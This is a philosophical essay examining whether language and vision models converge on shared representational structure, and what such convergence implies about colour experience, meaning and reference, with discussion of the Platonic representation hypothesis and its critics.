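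Shared structure supports the claim that two speakers have the same knowledge of how colours are related. Someone whose judgements consistently place orange between red and yellow knows something about orange, whether she learned it by looking or by listening. This knowledge comes in degrees, and the experiments measure it fairly directly. It might help a blind woman who gained her sight to work out which colour was which. She would also need to know facts that break the symmetry of an evenly spaced colour circle, for example that vivid yellow is lighter than vivid blue.

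Knowing how colours relate to one another is not the same as experiencing them. A woman who has never seen anything can rank red as closer to orange than to green without experiencing red. The philosopher Keith Allen similarly observes in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that language models can produce a structure that matches ours, but that it doesn't follow that they have conscious experiences of colour.

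### Is there more to an experience than its place?

A structuralist about experience can accept all this. She claims that an experience is defined by its relations to other experiences, whereas a blind person's rankings reflect relations among beliefs or words. When two people both have colour experiences, she can ask what could still differ if all the relations matched. Red is close to orange and far from green, turns pink when it becomes paler, and seems warm. If nothing else in colour space has all of these relations, an inverted spectrum is impossible, not just undetectable. Her view also explains why we readily accept that colour-blind people see colours differently, since their experiences have a different structure.

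Allen's article raises a difficulty about holism. One difference in a structure affects relations throughout it, so if each experience depends on all its relations, someone who sees red differently must see every colour differently. The structuralist can reply, as she did about concepts, that experiences may be more or less alike, and that moving one colour changes only a small share of the distances between colours.

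Her opponent thinks she has the explanation backwards. Red resembles orange more than it resembles green because of what each color is like, and we can't work out what the colors are like from the resemblances alone. A file of GPT-4's ratings contains nearly the same pattern of similarities, but nobody thinks the file has experiences. If the structuralist replies that the pattern must hold among experiences, she is relying on something besides the pattern, much as Russell needed to know more about a relation than its structure. The opponent then sees no reason why the same pattern couldn't hold among experiences of a different kind.

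The opponent has a strong case that structure is not a complete account of experience, because the ratings show that a system can reproduce the relations between colours without any evidence that it feels anything. The comparisons may still be useful. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) proposes using them alongside integrated information theory, an attempt to explain experience by the causal structure inside a system. Any structure the theory predicts for an experience of colour would have to fit the similarities people report.

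People also have more in common than their ratings. The University of Tübingen's *signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* reports that researchers worked out what colour a person was looking at from brain signals recorded in other people. If similar brains respond to red in similar ways, that is a further reason to think two sighted people experience it similarly. This reason doesn't apply to a language model, however closely its ratings match theirs.

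## Why do the structures agree, and does the reason carry meaning with it?

Two sighted people judge colours alike partly because they have similar eyes and brains. GPT-3.5 has neither, so its partial agreement with them must have another cause. Perhaps the text it learned from preserved similarities that the writers saw. Agreement between other systems could have other causes, and we would draw different conclusions from each about what the systems represent.

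| Possible cause of agreement | Observation that would favour it | What would follow about content |
|---|---|---|
| All the data come from one world | Systems with different senses and purposes agree more as their data become richer | The systems carry information about the same things |
| People made or selected the data | Agreement fades where human senses and interests no longer shape the data | The systems may represent the world only as people experience or describe it |
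| Developers train networks in similar ways | Agreement changes with the training method while the data stay the same | Very little, because the agreement would reflect the methods |
| Large spaces match by chance | Scores are no higher than when researchers shuffle the pairs | Nothing, because there would be no real agreement to explain |

Several of these causes could operate together.

### Three events and two records

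Huh and colleagues think the structures agree mainly because all the data come from one world. They support this with a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events, which cameras, writers and other observers record.

For example, imagine a street where only dogs, cats and trucks go past. The table shows 16 typical pairs of events that happen close together, with the earlier event in the row and the later one in the column.

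| | dog | cat | truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| truck | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares these counts with the counts expected by chance. A dog followed by a cat makes up 1/16 of the pairs, which is the chance level of 4/16 × 4/16, so their PMI is 0. A dog and a truck occur together half as often as they would by chance, which gives −1. Two dogs occur together twice as often as they would by chance, which gives 1.

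Now suppose that a camera photographs every event and a neighbour writes a sentence about it. In the idealised world, each kind of event always produces the same photograph and the same sentence, and no two kinds share either. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The photographs occur near one another exactly as often as the events do, and so do the sentences. All three therefore have the same table of PMI values.
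2. A contrastive learner learns to tell items that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot products between its embeddings approach the PMI values plus a constant, much as they do in word2vec.
3. A learner that sees only the photographs and a learner that sees only the sentences therefore reach the same table, apart from the constant.
4. The dot products determine the distances between embeddings, and the constant cancels out. So the two learners end up with the same structure.

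To check the last step, we can calculate the squared distance between dog and cat by adding each one's dot product with itself and subtracting twice their dot product with each other. This gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for both learners, although neither has seen any of the other's data.

The argument also requires events to be associated with themselves strongly enough compared with other events. If dogs were usually followed by cats and hardly ever by other dogs, the same sum could be negative, but a squared distance between points can't be. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists when this condition holds. They admit that the condition is somewhat strict, but they don't think convergence requires an exact fit.

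They also tested the idea on real colours by counting how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranging the colours by PMI. The result roughly matched both CIELAB and the arrangement of 20 colour words in language models. A single world behind all the data would explain this, but so would shared human senses, because ordinary cameras record the light that human eyes detect.

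### One caption for two animals

Real captions don't correspond one-to-one with events. If the neighbour writes "a pet went past" for both dogs and cats, no learner can recover the difference from her sentences. Photographs can't show a belief in freedom of speech, and Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse.

One event can also have many captions, and people don't choose between them at random. Rex's owner writes "Rex is off again" in letters about her family, while a stranger writes "stray dog" in a complaint to the council. The surrounding sentences differ, so the positions a learner gives the two captions depend on the writers as well as on the dog. The variety would matter little if a writer chose at random between, say, "a dog went past" and "there goes a dog", because both would have the same surroundings and the learner would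 put them in the same place.

Huh and colleagues accept that their proof covers only one-to-one observation. They suggest that in other cases, two models will agree up to a limit set by how much information their data share and by the models' capacity. As this predicts, more detailed captions raise agreement. But the gains Koepke and colleagues measured stopped too early for missing information to be the whole explanation.

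Ramidi and Scharp object, more basically, that many texts and images don't record observations at all. A novel doesn't report events that a camera could also have photographed, and neither does an AI-generated picture.

Huh and colleagues also give three reasons why larger and more capable models should agree more. The more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Ramidi and Scharp reply that these reasons explain why agreement might grow, but not why there is any. The first reason is also weaker than it looks, because networks that give identical answers can still have different structures. The tendency toward simple solutions may limit how much those structures can differ, as weight decay did in Shi and colleagues' linear networks.

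### Similar training, or chance

Training methods could make embedding spaces look alike regardless of the data. Many contrastive methods, for example, spread embeddings over the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. Ramidi and Scharp compare this to ZIP files, which have the same format whether they contain photographs or spreadsheets.

We can test part of this explanation with the shuffled captions that Gröger and colleagues used to correct for chance. Shuffling changes which caption goes with which image but leaves the overall shape and size of both spaces unchanged. Any agreement that comes only from shape or size should therefore survive the shuffle. Agreement about nearest neighbours stayed well above the shuffled level, so it must depend on what is in the images and captions. The evidence that models agree about all the distances is weaker, and similar training or chance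 could still explain much of that agreement.

### Human eyes and human purposes

The contents of images and captions depend on people as well as on the world. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary photographs record only wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, usually from human eye level. Sound recordings cover the frequencies people hear. Developers often want their systems to resemble people, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could also produce convergence, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

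The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that systems agree to the extent that they developed under the same constraints. These include an animal's senses, body, surroundings and goals, or a network's architecture, training data and training task.

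One world and shared constraints would both produce some agreement, so the disagreements are better evidence of which explanation is right. If all capable systems are approaching the same model of the world, the remaining differences should mostly be errors peculiar to each system. If constraints are responsible, systems with the same constraints should differ from the rest in the same ways. Bosch and colleagues point out that many vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects where people rely on shape, and that species whose environments overlap still represent those environments differently.

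Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do well on many tasks, so the bee is not a clear counterexample. The results of Koepke and colleagues are harder for them to explain. Vision models share fine detail with one another that they don't share with language models, so the mismatch between vision and language models is not just error specific to each model. Koepke and colleagues describe the models as having overlapping Umwelten.

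But Bosch and colleagues allow that sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, because the obstacle is there. The most plausible explanation is that the world supplies the patterns, and a system's senses and purposes determine which ones it picks up.

Better tests would separate the two influences. Ramidi and Scharp suggest training models on simulated worlds whose underlying structure researchers know, and comparing different human cultures and species. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe (2026) proposes galaxies as a test, because astronomers can check any structure the models share against physical quantities they already use.

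Even if human senses and interests explain much of the agreement, two models can still refer to the same things, since people who photograph dogs and people who write about them are dealing with the same animals. But the models might represent only what people notice about dogs.

### Dragons, lukewarm water and emeralds

Ramidi and Scharp complain that the Platonic hypothesis runs together five claims that people could accept or reject separately.

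| Hypothesis | What it claims | What it depends on | Ramidi and Scharp's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational alignment | Embeddings of different languages and kinds of data share a structure | None of the others | Accept |
| Convergent alignment | The shared structure is growing | Representational alignment | No position |
| Alignment accuracy | The shared structure represents the world accurately | Representational alignment | No position |
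| Increasing accuracy | The shared structure is becoming more accurate | Alignment accuracy | No position |
| Platonic representation | The shared structure represents the fundamental structure of reality | Alignment accuracy | Reject |

One argument against the Platonic claim is that words can share a structure without standing for anything. "Dragon" and its Portuguese counterpart do, and pictures of dragons are likewise represented near pictures of serpents, but dragons don't exist, so they can't have caused these similarities.

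Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", seem to describe our reactions as much as the world. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first and hot to the second. Even a word that does stand for something, such as "good" on some theories of ethics, may not stand for anything fundamental.

Their last example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their version, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Grue" seems artificial compared with "green". But if we also define "bleen" by swapping the two colours, we can define "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", and then "green" seems artificial. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that a shared structure containing "green" doesn't show that green is one of the world's basic categories.

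The example also raises a problem about content, because every green emerald photographed so far is also grue. A model's "green" state therefore has the same co-occurrences whether it stands for green things or grue things, and we can't find out which by comparing the model with another trained on the same sort of data.

Huh and colleagues can answer some of this. In a footnote, they allow an "event" to be anything that links observations, with no further physical meaning. A page of a fairy tale could then count as an event that links a picture of a dragon with a sentence about it. But if "reality" includes fairy tales, it is not the fundamental structure of the world.

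Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, similarly describe a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. They think Huh and colleagues invite a stronger reading by comparing their view to convergent realism, the idea that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth. The objections from dragons and lukewarm water are effective against the stronger reading but have little force against the modest one.

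### What is left for structure to do

Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by the way people make representations. Suppose one person photographs a dog and another describes it. The pixels and the words go into separate collections, and separate models compute embeddings from them. The embeddings have similar structures because the same patterns in human experience shaped both collections. The embeddings are about dogs because dogs were involved, in the right way, in producing them.

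On this account, a model's "dog" state seems to be about dogs entirely because dogs helped produce it. If two models had the same structure but dogs had played no part in producing one of them, that model's "dog" state would not be about dogs.

However, structure still matters in two ways. First, it helps identify which of a photograph's causes its embedding represents. The dog, the photographer, the lens and the sunlight all helped to produce the photograph, but its embedding lies near those of other photographs of dogs, taken by different people in different weather. This is a reason to say that the embedding represents the dog and not the photographer. The reason is not conclusive, because those photographs also have fur and four legs in common.

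Relations between words must also supply much of the meaning of a word like "dragon", since there were no dragons to help produce it. Its meaning depends largely on how it relates to words such as "serpent" and "monster". Ramidi and Scharp say that not every element of a system has to be about the world, as long as it belongs to a system that people created in the right way.

The weak point is the phrase "in the right way". If someone photographs a wolf at dusk and labels it "dog", a wolf has helped produce the embedding of "dog". An account of content has to explain why this is the wrong way. Ramidi and Scharp only sketch their theory, and they don't explain this.

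### What an alignment score leaves out

Landau and Keren argue that an alignment score can't settle the question either, because it compares relations within two systems and doesn't test what any state represents. They recommend that researchers instead identify the particular states that carry content, find out what those states cause inside the model, and show how they contribute to success or failure at a task. For instance, if switching off a state made a model stop recognising dogs but not wolves, that would be evidence that the state represents "dog" rather than "dog or wolf". Two models could have identical scores and give different results on such a test.

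They also think the chance correlations that Gröger and colleagues found in large models show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. But chance correlation and the disjunction problem are different difficulties, because the disjunction problem remains even when a correlation is not due to chance.

*Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that models are converging but denies that the mathematics supports a Platonic interpretation. Huh and colleagues compare tables of relations, and their idealised learners arrive at a table of co-occurrences. The calculation does not require an ideal object behind that table.

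The paper offers an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein observed that chess, football and patience may share no single feature that makes them all games, only overlapping similarities he called family resemblances. On this reading, categories are useful ways of compressing what we encounter, and pictures and words are connected because people use both in dealing with the physical world. The shared structure reflects these practices at one time. If that is right, models trained on material from different centuries should disagree about things that people have come to use differently.

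Using the word "dog" includes activities that involve actual dogs, such as calling and feeding them. A table of co-occurrences records only traces of these activities. This complicates the idea, which a structuralist might welcome, that models converge on a "relational system of use".

### Dogs and sandalwood

In all of these explanations except chance, the two systems share something besides their structure. To see whether shared structure alone amounts to shared meaning, we can imagine two systems whose structures match by chance.

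Suppose one network has learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of animal from photographs, and another has learned to recognise 1,000 perfumes from chemical sensors. Suppose also that, by coincidence, the 499,500 distances between the animal representations match those between the perfume representations. Only one way of pairing animals with perfumes preserves these distances, and it pairs dog with a sandalwood perfume.

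If two networks agreed on the nearest neighbour of all 1,000 items, that would be good reason to suspect a common cause. If each item's nearest neighbour were chosen at random from the other 999, the chance of such a match would be about one in 10^3000. Less surprising matches can arise when similar processes shape unrelated things. A family tree of beetles and a family tree of languages may look alike because both grow by branching. But very regular trees have many symmetries. A tree with eight tips that splits in two at every step has 128, so a match between two such trees would not single out one way of pairing their tips.

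Still, the coincidence is possible, and a theory of what content consists in has to cover it. A structuralist has to say that the networks' "dog" and "sandalwood" states have the same content. She can't object that the match is only partial, because it includes every concept in both networks. She could say that the shared content is narrow, and concerns neither dogs nor perfumes. That reply had some appeal in the case of Oscar and his double on Twin Earth, but those two also behave alike. The two networks have nothing in common except the distances between their states, and it is hard to see what thought or meaning they could share.

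An externalist says that each network represents whatever caused its states or gave them their functions, so one represents animals and the other represents perfumes. She therefore considers the match misleading evidence of shared meaning.

The externalist faces a harder question if an engineer replaces the perfume network's chemical sensors with the animal network's camera. The engineer also adds a fixed rotation to line up the two spaces, and swaps each perfume's label for the matching animal's. The network now names dogs correctly from the first photograph. An externalist who thinks content depends on present causes can say that the network's states began to represent animals when the engineer plugged in the camera. One who thinks it depends on a history of learning or selection may have to say that they don't represent animals yet, although the network already names dogs correctly. The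 structuralist has to say that the states have the same content now as when the network was sorting perfumes.
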